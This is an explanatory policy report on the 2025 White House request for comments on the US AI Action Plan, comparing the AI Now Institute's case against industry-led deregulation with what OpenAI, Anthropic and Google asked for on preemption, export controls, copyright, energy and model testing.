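# The AI Now Institute, the AI companies and the 2025 request for comments on the US AI Action Plan

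## The White House request and who answered it

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president, asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The plan, published on 23 July 2025, sets out the Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence. OSTP received more than 10,000 responses, including one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the AI industry, had by then spent years arguing that government should curb the power of such companies, and its published work often recommends federal policies opposed to those in their filings.

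### The order and the notice

The request followed from a change of president. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

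Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which appeared on 31 January in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser had 180 days to send him an action plan for achieving this. They also had to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. The order did not require anyone to consult the public, and under its closing clause it creates no right that a member of the public could enforce in court.

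OSTP consulted the public anyway, through a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency asks the public for views. It published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* in the Federal Register on 6 February 2025. NITRD, a small office that coordinates federal computing research, ran the RFI on OSTP's behalf.

OSTP's notice gave the plan two purposes. One repeated the order's language about dominance, and the other was "to ensure that unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". OSTP named the Biden order as an example of such requirements. The administration had therefore settled the direction of policy before it asked for views. Respondents could still call for more legal duties on AI companies, but they would be arguing against one of the plan's stated purposes.

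The list of topics was much broader than the aim, with some twenty entries that included chips, data centres, energy use, open-source development, cybersecurity, privacy, "risks, regulation and governance", safety standards, defence, the workforce, competition, intellectual property, government purchasing and export controls. Civil rights and discrimination were not on the list, though OSTP accepted comments on any relevant AI policy topic. OSTP asked for concrete policy actions and posed no specific questions.

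Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March 2025. That left a little over five weeks, although a later White House press release gave the period as seven. Respondents also had to state that the government could reuse their words in the plan without attribution. This makes influence harder to measure, because when a passage of the plan resembles a company's filing, no citation shows whether the filing was its source.

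A response to an RFI obliges the government to do very little. By contrast, when an agency makes a binding regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). OSTP was not making a rule and promised only to take comments "into consideration". The resulting plan had no force of law.

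Even the stronger procedure doesn't guarantee that public comments will change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. *Talking to a Brick Wall* examines an earlier consultation, held by a Commerce Department agency under the Biden order, on openly available AI models. It describes the dialogue as dysfunctional. The agency asked some 52 questions, and most people answered one or two.

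NITRD said it would also consider the responses when it updated the government's strategic plan for AI research. A separate request about that plan drew only 333 responses.

### The docket

On 21 March 2025, before the government had released anything, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported a count of 8,755 comments. NITRD published the collection, or docket, on its *Comments Received in Response to* page on 24 April. It holds 10,068 responses, after NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request.

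Most responses came from private individuals. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, counted about 755 responses, roughly one in thirteen, from companies, non-profits, state and local governments, professional associations and academics. More than 9,000 individuals sent the rest, and nearly all of them raised the risk that training AI models infringes copyright. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, sorted the same responses with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together. They describe the individuals' concern more broadly, as the impact of AI on life, and found that the other groups were more interested in how AI is developed. The two accounts are compatible, since copyright for an illustrator or a novelist is largely about making a living.

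It is unclear how much the number of comments mattered. Letters on this subject often come from organised campaigns. Tran and colleagues reproduce two near-identical letters from a federal AI docket they do not name, one signed by an animation artist and the other by a small-business owner. Both letters accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking special exceptions from copyright law. The researchers left such letters out of their analysis because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

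In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 organisations' responses closely and used a language model to classify the whole docket, setting aside 485 responses that contained no usable policy input. In their reading, industry put innovation, global competitiveness and a single federal rule ahead of everything else, while civil society stressed equity, accountability and democratic safeguards. However, their "civil society" category includes JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every private individual alongside the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, so it is a poor guide to what advocacy groups in particular wanted.

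The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, was probably the respondent whose concerns were closest to AI Now's. In *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, it objected that the proposed plan equated innovation with protecting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple.

OpenAI developed ChatGPT and relied heavily on Microsoft for money and computing power. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, sold the Claude models and had Amazon and Google as major investors. Google already dominated search, was one of the largest cloud providers, and developed its Gemini models in its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Each institution could submit only one response, but the three companies were also represented in a filing on copyright from AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

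### Preemption, export controls and fair use

Much of the argument in the docket turns on three areas of US law.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state law that conflicts with it gives way. Congress can also pass a statute that explicitly limits what states may regulate. Such a statute can set a minimum and let states demand more, set a single standard that states cannot exceed, or forbid states to act without creating any federal rule. The last option mattered in early 2025 because Congress had passed no general law on AI and several states were writing their own. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation from an agency to which Congress has given the power, so OSTP could not preempt state law by publishing a plan. Respondents who asked OSTP for preemption were mostly asking the administration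 to back legislation. Preemption also had supporters outside the AI companies. The IAPP found frequent calls for a national privacy law that would replace the states' separate ones.

Export controls are limits on selling certain goods and technology abroad. The most important goods for AI are advanced chips, which developers need in very large numbers to train and run their models. The Commerce Department decides which chips need a licence and for which countries, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Supporters want to slow a military and economic rival. Critics of broad controls say they reduce American firms' sales and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. The administration can act on export controls largely without Congress, which made them a more promising subject for a response to the White House than preemption was.

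Fair use is a doctrine of copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. To decide whether it applies, courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Training a model involves copying text, images or music on a huge scale, and AI companies say that fair use covers it. Many authors and artists disagree, and several newspapers and authors had sued by the time of the request, according to an earlier IAPP article. Courts settle fair use case by case, so the plan could not have decided the matter, but the administration could take a public side or propose a change in the statute.

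### The AI Now Institute

AI Now opened at New York University in November 2017. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, both came from the industry they set out to study. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* describes Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the head of Google's Open Research Group. The institute's early subjects were civil rights, biased data, safety and labour. In 2021 several of its members joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, to advise its chair on AI, and they were still there when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a 2023 report, the AI Now Institute named the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry as the core problem with AI. By this it means that a few large firms control AI's computing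 power, data and markets, and through them much of AI policy.

The institute has been independent of the university since mid-2022. In 2025 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West led it as co-executive directors. According to its website, it takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies, and is funded by foundation grants. *AI Now Institute*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site hostile to left-leaning groups, lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation among the funders. The profile gets the founding year wrong by a decade, so its other details may also be unreliable.

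AI Now had answered federal requests before, including one from OSTP. In 2021, OSTP and the National Science Foundation asked how to build a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who could not afford their own. The proposal's stated aim was to "democratize" AI research. In a joint comment of 1 October 2021, the AI Now Institute and the research institute Data & Society (2021) advised the government not to build it.

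The two institutes' central argument was that no public body could build computing facilities on the necessary scale in the short or medium term, so the government would have to license them from the large companies that already dominated the field. They argued that public money meant to widen access would then deepen researchers' dependence on those companies and make the companies harder to regulate. They added that large AI systems had already produced discriminatory results and heavy carbon emissions, and that the proposal left out legal, historical and community research that doesn't need much computing power. They asked for a pause until there was a way to protect the privacy of government data. They also attacked the idea of a technological "cold war" with China, which they said served technology firms and defence contractors and made any restraint on them look unpatriotic. In place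 of the shared resource, they wanted scholarships, fellowships for social researchers inside federal agencies, and public consultation with the communities that AI systems had harmed most.

OSTP had asked how to carry out a plan, and AI Now's comment disputed the assumptions behind it. One weakness in the argument is that researchers without computing power also depend on the companies for access to the models they want to examine, and declining to build a public resource does not end that dependence.

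Two years later AI Now applied the same analysis to the companies' business arrangements. In June 2023 Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, told the FTC that the cost of computing gave Amazon, Google and Microsoft an advantage over everyone else in AI. They wrote that new developers could enter the market only through a deal with one of these firms or a rival cloud provider, and included OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Google among their examples. They asked the FTC to consider structural remedies against the largest cloud companies, enforce competition law against practices such as tying products together, and clarify whether cloud providers may lawfully train models on the data they hold. No copy of an AI Now response to the 2025 request has surfaced, so its position on the Action Plan has to be inferred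 from its other publications.

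## AI Now's case against industry-led deregulation

The AI Now Institute's website shows no sign that the institute answered OSTP's request. It lists no policy briefs between 1 October 2024 and 14 October 2025, and its announcements include nothing from March 2025. These gaps are weak evidence that the institute did not respond, because the list of briefs also omits its 2023 comment to the FTC and its May 2025 testimony to Congress.

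The docket does not rule out a comment from AI Now either, because some of the files that NITRD posted carry a number instead of the sender's name, including the one containing Williams's *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance* (2025). AI Now could also have signed someone else's filing. It did not sign the one that the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) filed with two other groups, which asked for mandatory impact assessments and independent audits.

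*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) is AI Now's fullest statement of its position in 2025. AI Now published it on 3 June, almost three months after the RFI closed, for campaigners and unions as well as policymakers. It is probably blunter than a response to the White House would have been, and it gives more space to political organising.

### Control of computing power and customers

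AI Now's argument begins with the cost of building large models. Around 2012, it became clear that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already had the most of both, and Brennan and colleagues say that these companies quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. The companies' laboratories then came to dominate the main research conferences, which pushed the field further towards methods that only large companies could afford. On this account, the pursuit of scale was a choice that suited the companies making it, and AI could have developed differently.

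At the start of 2023, a group of new developers seemed likely to disrupt the market. Two years later, Brennan and colleagues counted six main players: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had been among the new developers, but both depended on larger firms.

OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft is an example of this dependence. Microsoft supplied computing power at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud services and to share its future revenue. By 2025 OpenAI could buy computing power elsewhere, but Microsoft still had a right to 20 per cent of its revenue and access to its intellectual property. New cloud companies were in a similar position. CoreWeave marketed itself as a solution to the shortage of computing power, but its financial documents, released as it prepared to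 sell shares to the public, showed that it had heavy debts and relied almost entirely on Microsoft and other large firms as customers.

A developer also needs a way to reach users, and the largest firms already have one. Google can put its Gemini models into its search engine, Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to office software that businesses already pay for, and Apple controls the iPhone. During the federal monopoly case against Google, OpenAI said it would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that even successful new developers cannot reach the public without the infrastructure of the established firms. ChatGPT's history counts against this claim, since it found a mass audience without its own browser or search engine.

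In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's latest one at a fraction of the computing cost. This further challenged AI Now's account, because owning data centres may matter less if good models become cheap to build. Brennan and colleagues reply that the cloud companies benefit either way. When computing power is scarce, they control the supply. When models become more efficient, each query costs them less, and people use AI so much more that total demand still rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. They also note that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly 17 per cent of its value.

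An argument in which the same firms win under opposite conditions is hard to test, and one day's share prices are not a very good test of it. The point about customers seems stronger. If models become cheap and interchangeable, the firms that own the software and devices through which people use them should gain.

### General intelligence and the race with China

AI Now argues that governments would help these firms because the companies have tied their plans to two goals that politicians find hard to refuse: artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, and victory over China. The firms' control of the market doesn't by itself explain why governments would help them.

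Brennan and colleagues call AGI "the argument to end all arguments". Because AGI is supposed to solve so many problems, pursuing it can take priority over any other use of money or land, but nobody has settled what would count as reaching it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it as $100 billion in profits. Brennan and colleagues cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's effect on the climate, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. By that reasoning, it makes sense to build more data centres and rely on AGI for a solution.

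They also doubt that AGI is close, and cite a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is a weaker guide than it was in June 2025. But the argument about costs doesn't depend on the survey, because a government that expected AGI within a few years would still have to decide who should pay for the data centres and on what terms.

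AI Now extends the complaint to people who warn that AGI could destroy humanity. In its view, they encourage investment by making AI look more powerful than it is, and they draw attention away from people AI systems already harm. This view separates AI Now from many AI safety organisations that also want regulation. But a warning can be correct even if it helps the companies.

Since the mid-2010s, according to Brennan and colleagues, industry has used the idea of an AI arms race with China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. More recently, the idea has also become an argument for public investment, subsidies and export controls. They trace this change to the Biden administration, which promoted AI as a matter of economic and national security but attached some conditions to its support. President Trump continued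 that support without the conditions.

Not all companies have benefited from this. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that export controls closed a huge market to American suppliers and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. That fits better with different companies winning different arguments than with government simply serving industry.

Much of the public support takes the form of tax breaks and electricity deals. In 2019 Indiana exempted data centres from sales tax on equipment and energy for up to 50 years. One local utility estimated that a data centre using 1,000 megawatts would spend $492.6 million a year on electricity. At Indiana's ordinary 7 per cent rate, the state would give up about $34 million a year in tax on that electricity, or more than $1.7 billion over 50 years. But Indiana passed the law several years before the boom in generative AI, so competition between states explains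 it better than competition with China.

Electricity customers may also carry some of the risk. Utilities plan to spend billions of dollars on new infrastructure for data centres, but Brennan and colleagues report that minimum contracts for such large customers average only two years. If demand for AI falls, the companies can leave, and the utilities and their other customers must cover the cost. Forecasts of electricity demand may be too high, because a developer often asks several utilities for power for the same project and each one counts the request. AI Now concludes that the industry is making itself too big to fail, with the public underwriting a much more speculative business than the banks or carmakers that governments have rescued.

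AI Now also disputes that looser rules make the country more secure. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, published a report on 21 April 2025 that, according to AI Now's announcement, concerns the national security risks from weakened AI safety frameworks. Brennan and colleagues warn that attackers can plant harmful material on web pages that models learn from, or trick a model into revealing sensitive data. They add that if banks, hospitals and schools all rely on one cloud provider, a single failure could disrupt all of them. Of AI Now's arguments, this one probably had the best chance of persuading the Trump administration, because here the institute accepts national security as a goal and disagrees only about how to reach it.

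### Is AI overregulated?

On 22 July 2025, the day before the White House published its plan, Kak told reporters that Americans should reject the administration's claim that the industry is overregulated. According to the AI Now Institute, she expected officials to answer every question about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?"

AI Now rejects the claim first because, without a general AI law, there was very little federal regulation to remove. Brennan and colleagues saw the most progress in the Biden order and a related memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Both let the government hold companies to account through its own purchases and use of AI, but the Trump administration had since replaced them. Most government work on AI safety was voluntary, and companies including Anthropic helped set the testing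 standards.

AI Now also cites the companies' own record. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, by AI Now's account, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned the governor, Gavin Newsom, about the effect on California's innovation economy, and he vetoed the bill. By contrast, a later California bill, SB 813, would have let developers certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence when people sued them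 for harm, according to Brennan and colleagues.

This history shows that support for regulation in general often disappeared when legislators proposed a particular law. The objections to SB 1047 may still have been right, since a company can favour regulation and think a particular bill is badly drafted.

The dispute became more urgent in May 2025, when members of Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. Kak testified against it before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 21 May, according to the AI Now Institute. Companies had complained that different state laws were hard to follow. A single federal standard would have addressed this complaint, but the moratorium, which the Senate later rejected, would have suspended the state rules without creating one.

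AI Now also denies that regulation and innovation are opposites. Brennan and colleagues argue that stable rules and competition enforcement help new firms enter a market. Their example is the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia tried to buy. Regulators opposed the takeover, and after it collapsed, Arm sold shares to the public and beat its quarterly forecasts. One company's success is weak evidence for a general claim about regulation, and the example is about merger control, which many people who dislike AI-specific rules also support.

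Two analyses of the comments are relevant to AI Now's account of the industry and the public. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster technological development, used AI to extract recommendations from all the responses. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found that the leading AI developers focused on infrastructure, global engagement and deregulation, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. The newsletter Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you* also relied on AI summaries, and found that most members of the public who wrote in wanted regulation. People who answer a government notice are not a representative sample, but their responses give little support to the idea that the public felt held back by too many rules.

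AI Now still opposed industry-led deregulation in September 2026. Myers West told an interviewer that month, in remarks the institute published, that nobody gains from "an unregulated sector that's engaged in the race to the bottom".

### What AI Now wants, and who would enforce it

AI Now wants to hold AI companies accountable through enforceable duties. Brennan and colleagues call their policy programme "zero trust", a computer security term for systems that trust no user without verification. They propose outright limits on the most harmful uses of AI, rules that cover a system from development to use, and an end to companies evaluating their own products. In their summary, they call for action by the states, the federal government and other countries, but don't say which agency would be responsible. In the United States, Congress or a state legislature would have to pass most of these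 rules, and state attorneys general usually enforce state laws of this kind.

Competition policy has clearer enforcers. The Justice Department and the FTC can sue companies under existing law, and a court can order a company to change its behaviour or sell part of its business. When *Artificial Power* came out, the Justice Department was asking courts to make Google sell Chrome and break up its advertising technology business. AI Now supported both requests, but Brennan and colleagues warned that even if the government won, these cases would not reach the source of the AI industry's power, because the administration was mainly concerned with censorship by online platforms. That September, the judge in the search case declined to order the sale of Chrome.

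OMB would be the enforcer for AI that the government buys and uses, and it can set conditions for federal agencies without waiting for Congress. AI Now says it sent OMB its views on such conditions in December 2023, and that the Trump administration's replacement memos do little to impose accountability and are meant mainly to speed up purchases.

State and local governments have the most direct control over data centres. State utility regulators approve some special electricity contracts, often without opposition and with many details confidential. State legislatures decide on tax exemptions, and local authorities decide where companies may build. AI Now wants communities to have a say in these decisions and companies to pay their full share of the costs. It points to the Netherlands and Chile, where local campaigns led to pauses in construction, and to an Indiana consumer group that has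 called for a moratorium on the largest new data centres.

AI Now relies mainly on unions to protect workers. Brennan and colleagues describe worker organising as the clearest path to protection from AI, because employees can bargain over how their employer uses it. A union contract can bind an employer without any new law, but it covers only the workers the union represents and puts no duty on the company that developed the model.

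More than 90 organisations joined AI Now in launching the People's AI Action Plan on 22 July 2025, including the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, consumer groups and environmental campaigners. Their joint statement, which AI Now published, accused the industry of supplying a "wishlist" of policies for the US AI Action Plan. The coalition wanted teachers, workers, health-care providers and parents to decide where AI is used, including whether to use some systems at all. It left detailed policies to its members and named no enforcement body, which probably made it easier for such different groups to sign. The announcement does not mention any response by AI Now to the RFI.

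The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025), which is in the docket, makes a more specific version of the argument about concentration of power. It reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold two-thirds of the global cloud market and that Nvidia holds 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. Open Markets asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block harmful mergers and partnerships and, where a company had abused a monopoly, to seek the sale of businesses such as its cloud division. It also wanted government to regulate cloud computing as a public utility and to require consent before companies train AI on creative work. The two institutes are allies, and Open Markets staff gave feedback on *Artificial Power* and later joined the People's AI Action Plan, but they disagree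 about what government should build. Open Markets wanted public investment in computing power and open-source models, including the National AI Research Resource, which AI Now had advised OSTP in 2021 not to create. It presented its proposals as a better way for the United States to lead the world in AI, whereas Brennan and colleagues want a programme of public innovation "without AI at the center".

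## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked OSTP for more electricity, faster permits and wider use of AI in government, while AI Now wanted communities to be able to refuse data centres and AI systems. The companies disagreed with each other most over which countries should be able to buy American chips and whether the law should ever require a developer to test its models.

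### OpenAI on state laws

OpenAI's filing is a 15-page letter of 13 March 2025 from Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Lehane (2025) describes a contest between "democratic AI" and the AI of the Chinese Communist Party, and says the Party is determined to lead the world by 2030. He treats DeepSeek's recent model as evidence that the American lead is narrow and shrinking, though he rates the model no higher than several American ones. He says China can direct money, energy and talent by command, and can press its AI on countries that need infrastructure funds. He argues that China also gains when American states regulate AI, because their laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and when democracies restrict training on copyrighted work that Chinese developers will use anyway. OpenAI's requests on state law and copyright follow from this argument.

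Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators that year. He proposed that companies voluntarily let the federal government examine their models and keep it informed about risks and new capabilities. They would deal with a single office in the Commerce Department, perhaps a reworked version of the US AI Safety Institute, which already had agreements with developers to test advanced models. In return, the government would give them classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts and "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of the most advanced models. His example of such a rule was California's vetoed SB 1047. Lehane told Bloomberg, in an interview that appears in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), that avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive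 to participate.

OpenAI concedes in a footnote to the proposal that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House could therefore set up the office and the testing, but it could not give companies preemption, the main benefit they were supposed to receive. The footnote attracted attention again in December 2025, when President Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that opponents of the order would quote the footnote in court.

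The complaint about state bills was also much broader than the proposed remedy. A few days later, *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) put the number of bills at 893, on subjects as varied as political deception, fake intimate images and the use of AI by utilities during natural disasters. Preempting rules on the security of advanced models would leave many of these bills unaffected.

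Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told Nguyen that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen objected that OpenAI offered no national framework to replace the state laws. Lehane did propose federal technical standards, but companies could choose whether to take part. Those that stayed out would presumably remain under state law, so the proposal would not have produced a single set of rules for the industry.

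Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was much harsher in *OpenAI #11*. He read the proposal as a demand for immunity from all liability and called it incoherent as law. The proposal actually offers relief only to participating companies and specifies only one kind of state rule. But it leaves the other "liability protections" undefined, so his suspicion has some basis. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* was more sympathetic and warned that a patchwork of restrictive state laws could cost the United States its lead over China.

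### OpenAI's other requests

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. A country could join if it committed to using AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom and if it posed little risk of passing chips on to China. He also wanted to remove the caps on how much computing power a country could buy, and to keep the middle tier for countries with a record of letting chips leak. China and its allies would stay in the bottom tier, and the government could extend the controls on them to chips for running models on a large scale.

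Lehane also called for co-ordinated global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips. He warned that China could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. Mowshowitz saw this as an attempt to ban a competitor. He pointed out that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and the company can't alter a downloaded copy or collect data from someone who runs it privately. This is a good answer for existing copies, but it doesn't cover DeepSeek's own online service or flaws a developer hides in a model before releasing it.

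Lehane argued that fair use protects training on copyrighted works because OpenAI's models extract patterns from the works and do not replace them in the market. He criticised the European Union for letting copyright owners opt out of AI training, and Britain for considering the same approach. He wrote that if Chinese developers could use everything and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

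Lehane's requests were milder. He asked the government to weigh in on court cases where important principles were at stake, resist foreign copyright rules, monitor how much data American companies could obtain, and release more government data. He told Bloomberg that the released data could include health-care information, according to Insurance Journal. He complained that American law has no copyright statute that clearly protects training, but he did not ask for one.

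Mowshowitz thought the position on fair use was defensible, though he preferred a compulsory licence that would pay creators, as radio stations pay for music. He found it absurd to claim that losing some training data would decide the race. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* made a similar objection about having to pay for data. Its author disclosed having a partner who worked at Anthropic and doing work for the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI. The objection is still strong, because Lehane compared free access with no access and left out paid licences.

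Platformer added that OpenAI was using DeepSeek to justify policies it had sought before the Chinese company became well known. When it announced the filing, OpenAI (2025) said its proposals built on a policy paper it released in January.

OpenAI asked for more public financial support than the other two companies. Lehane backed a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. He proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to speed up power lines, fibre-optic cables and gas pipelines. Developers in "AI Economic Zones" would get faster permits and exemptions from some environmental reviews. His proposals would also require AI companies to provide computing power to public universities.

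Mowshowitz liked the plans for faster permits but called the tax incentives an unnecessary handout, since private investors were happy to build. Lehane also wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure. He argued for public finance because newcomers struggle to compete with the established cloud companies. AI Now makes much the same observation but concludes that public money would strengthen the large firms.

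The last group of requests concerned the government as a customer. According to Lehane, a federal security review of an AI product took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He wanted a faster route for products that met set criteria, such as having a model in the top 20 on a recognised test. He also wanted agencies to be able to try products on real data before full approval. He asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified material and to speed up AI companies' clearances for this work. OpenAI stood to gain directly from all of these changes as a supplier.

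### Anthropic's forecast and requests

Anthropic (2025) had filed a week earlier, on 6 March, and based its ten-page submission on a forecast that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person would, work on their own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. It stated without qualification that these systems would be built under the current administration. In a summary on its website, Anthropic said more firmly that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) was sceptical of the forecast and described Anthropic as the only AI company with an official forecast of this kind.

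Anthropic put government testing first because its forecast that powerful AI was two years away left officials little time to learn how to recognise a dangerous model. It reported what it called a concerning improvement in the ability of its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to support parts of biological weapons development. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the person asking was clearly malicious, though Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to be a direct threat to national security.

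Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and have the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies and AI companies. It said the government would need classified computing facilities and a team that understood both AI and security. If evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, Anthropic wrote, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, or whether its own findings on biological weapons counted.

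On export controls, Anthropic made several specific requests:

- Restrict the H20, a chip introduced in 2024 for sale to China. It is worse than the leading H100 chip for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts.
- Require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.
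- Lower the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without a licence. The diffusion rule let through orders of fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, and did not count them towards a country's cap.
- Give more money to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls.

Chip controls achieve little if a rival can steal the finished model. Anthropic therefore asked for classified channels between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies, quicker security clearances and new NIST standards for protecting the computers that train and run models. The government could encourage better security by requiring it of companies that sell AI to federal agencies.

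Anthropic expected training a single leading model to take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary for an online forum, put the 50 gigawatts at about 4 per cent of US grid capacity. The company wanted faster permits, the use of federal land and, possibly, a share of existing federal funds. It warned that developers might otherwise move abroad, where their models would be easier to steal.

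Anthropic also suggested that agencies find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI where appropriate. To track AI's economic effects, it proposed that the Census Bureau ask people and businesses in more detail how they use AI, and that the White House examine how far investment in computing power was driving growth. Officials would also study how AI might affect the tax base, which matters because the US government depends heavily on taxing wages.

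Anthropic's filing takes no position on state AI laws and mentions state governments only in connection with permits for energy and data centres. It also does not address copyright, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* noted. But Anthropic was represented in the AI Progress coalition's separate filing on copyright, so the omission is poor evidence that it disagreed with OpenAI on fair use.

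In *AI #107*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's proposals a "least you can do" agenda. He supported nearly all of them, but observed that apart from the export controls they placed no burdens or duties on anyone outside government. He thought this far too modest for a company that expected such powerful systems within a few years. Anthropic's conditional support for mandatory testing is a partial exception, but none of the actions it listed would have made testing a legal requirement. Platformer suggested that Anthropic was being tactical, presenting AI risks as national security problems because the administration had little patience for talk of safety.

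### Google on liability, data and energy

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is 12 pages long and also dated 13 March. Google argued that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to the harm bad regulation can do. It asked the administration to support federal legislation preempting state laws that affect the most advanced models, and a national approach to privacy. Unlike OpenAI, it did not offer access to its models in return. For particular uses of AI, such as medicine, it preferred to rely on each sector's existing rules, with new intervention only where a need had been demonstrated.

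IBM and the lobbying group TechNet also asked for preemption in their filings, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). TechNet proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models until the country adopted national standards. The state-law moratorium in Congress was broader and did not depend on such standards.

Google defended fair use and other copyright exceptions, arguing that they let AI learn from public material without much harm to copyright owners and spare developers long, unpredictable negotiations. This was a more modest argument than OpenAI's warning about losing to China. Google also wanted privacy law to exempt publicly available information, and it wanted to keep a procedure for challenging patents that the government had granted by mistake.

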